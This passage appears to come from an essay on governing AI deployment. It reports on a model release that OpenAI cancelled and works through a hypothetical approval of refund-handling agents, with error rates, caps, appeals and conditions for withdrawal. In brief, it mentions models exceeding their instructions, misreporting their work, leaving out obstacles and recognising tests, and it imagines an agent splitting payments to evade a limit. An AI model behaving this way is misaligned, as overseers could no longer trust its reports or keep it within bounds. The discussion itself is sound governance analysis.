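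The decision involved a trade-off. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, the model had become less likely to give up on hard tasks. But it did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* says the original Wall Street Journal report did not name them.

OpenAI judged the evidence itself. Its researchers flagged the behaviour, and Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, explained the decision publicly. The news reports do not mention any outside judge or say who made the final decision. Safety and commercial interest may also have favoured the same choice, because customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. The case therefore shows little about what OpenAI would do with a model that was dangerous but popular with customers.

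OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, less than two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* by thezvi quotes the system card, OpenAI's own safety report on the model. GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well on most alignment evaluations as GPT-6 Astra, the version already on the market. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and it showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested.

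Poor reporting was one of the two reasons Jain gave for shelving GPT-6.1. To tell whether GPT-6.2 met the standard that GPT-6.1 missed, outsiders would need to know that standard and both models' scores. Writing down the pass mark before testing makes it harder for anyone, including the company's own managers, to lower it for the next model.

### A worked decision

Suppose the refund company wants its agents to decide claims of up to $200 without approval. About 20,000 such claims arrive each month, and 18,000 of them are valid. The project team makes this case:

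| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents refuse no more than 1.5% of valid claims | They refused 24 of 3,000 valid held-out claims (0.8%, with a 95% interval from 0.5% to 1.1%); employees had refused 45 | Claims unlike those in the test |
| A sudden fault costs no more than $6,000 | A rolling hourly cap halted all payments in a test | A type of payment that the cap does not cover |
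| Staff can stop the agents within 15 minutes | An unannounced drill at 3 a.m. took 9 minutes | New staff who have not practised |
| A thief cannot take more than $400 a month through one bank account | Attacks from two wargames failed on a test copy | A path that neither red team found |

A fraud specialist from outside the project writes the case against deployment and finds two gaps in the testing. First, the 3,000 claims were all in English. The team tried only 40 valid claims in other languages, and the agents refused 2 of them, which is consistent with an error rate anywhere from about 1% to 17%. Second, none of the test claims came from January, when returns peak.

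Helen Marsh, the company's director of customer operations, decides whether to deploy the agents. She can refuse the launch, reduce its scope or stop the agents later without anyone's approval. She controls the budget for appeals, and her bonus does not depend on the project. If the board overrules her, the record will show that it did and that it answers for the result. The engineers answer for the accuracy of the tests, and the employee on duty at night answers only for following the procedure for stopping the agents.

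Without this authority, Marsh would be another moral crumple zone. Barrett and colleagues recommend listing the organisation, rather than named employees, as the author of a safety case, partly because people are uncomfortable criticising a colleague's work. The company can follow this advice and still name the person who decides.

Marsh approves the agents for claims in English from February 1 to July 31. Employees continue to decide claims in other languages. The hourly cap and a limit of $400 a month per bank account apply to every kind of payment, including gift cards, and the agents cannot change either one.

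At the tested error rate, the agents would wrongly refuse about 144 valid claims a month. Employees would wrongly refuse about 270, but customers the agents wrongly refuse still need a way to contest the decision. Each refusal includes the reason and a link where the customer can reply in their own words. An employee reads the reply before seeing the agent's reasoning, can pay the refund immediately and must answer within two working days.

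If the agents correctly refuse 1,900 invalid claims as well as wrongly refusing 144 valid ones, they refuse 2,044 in all. If 30% of those customers appeal and each appeal takes 10 minutes, the appeals will take about 102 hours a month, which one full-time employee can handle. About 43 of the 144 wrongly refused customers would appeal. If the employee corrects 80% of those errors, about 109 customers would still go without a refund they were owed. Marsh therefore requires staff to search for similar refusals whenever an appeal succeeds, and to check 300 randomly chosen refusals each month.

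The random check also helps show when to reopen the decision. The company expects about 21 of the 300 refusals to be wrong. Chance alone would very rarely produce 35 or more, so the company halts automatic refusals if the check finds that many. The company also reopens the decision if the vendor changes the model, if the company enters a new country, if payments reach the hourly cap twice in a month, or if an agent splits a payment even once to get around the $200 limit. The approval lapses if Marsh does not renew it by July 31.

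Whenever the approval ends, employees have to take back all 20,000 claims. At 5 minutes each, that is nearly 1,700 hours a month, or more than ten full-time jobs. If the company has dismissed the people who used to do this work, switching the agents off will be very hard, even if its withdrawal conditions require it. Marsh therefore has to keep enough trained staff or arrange for others to step in, and include their cost when she calculates what the agents save.
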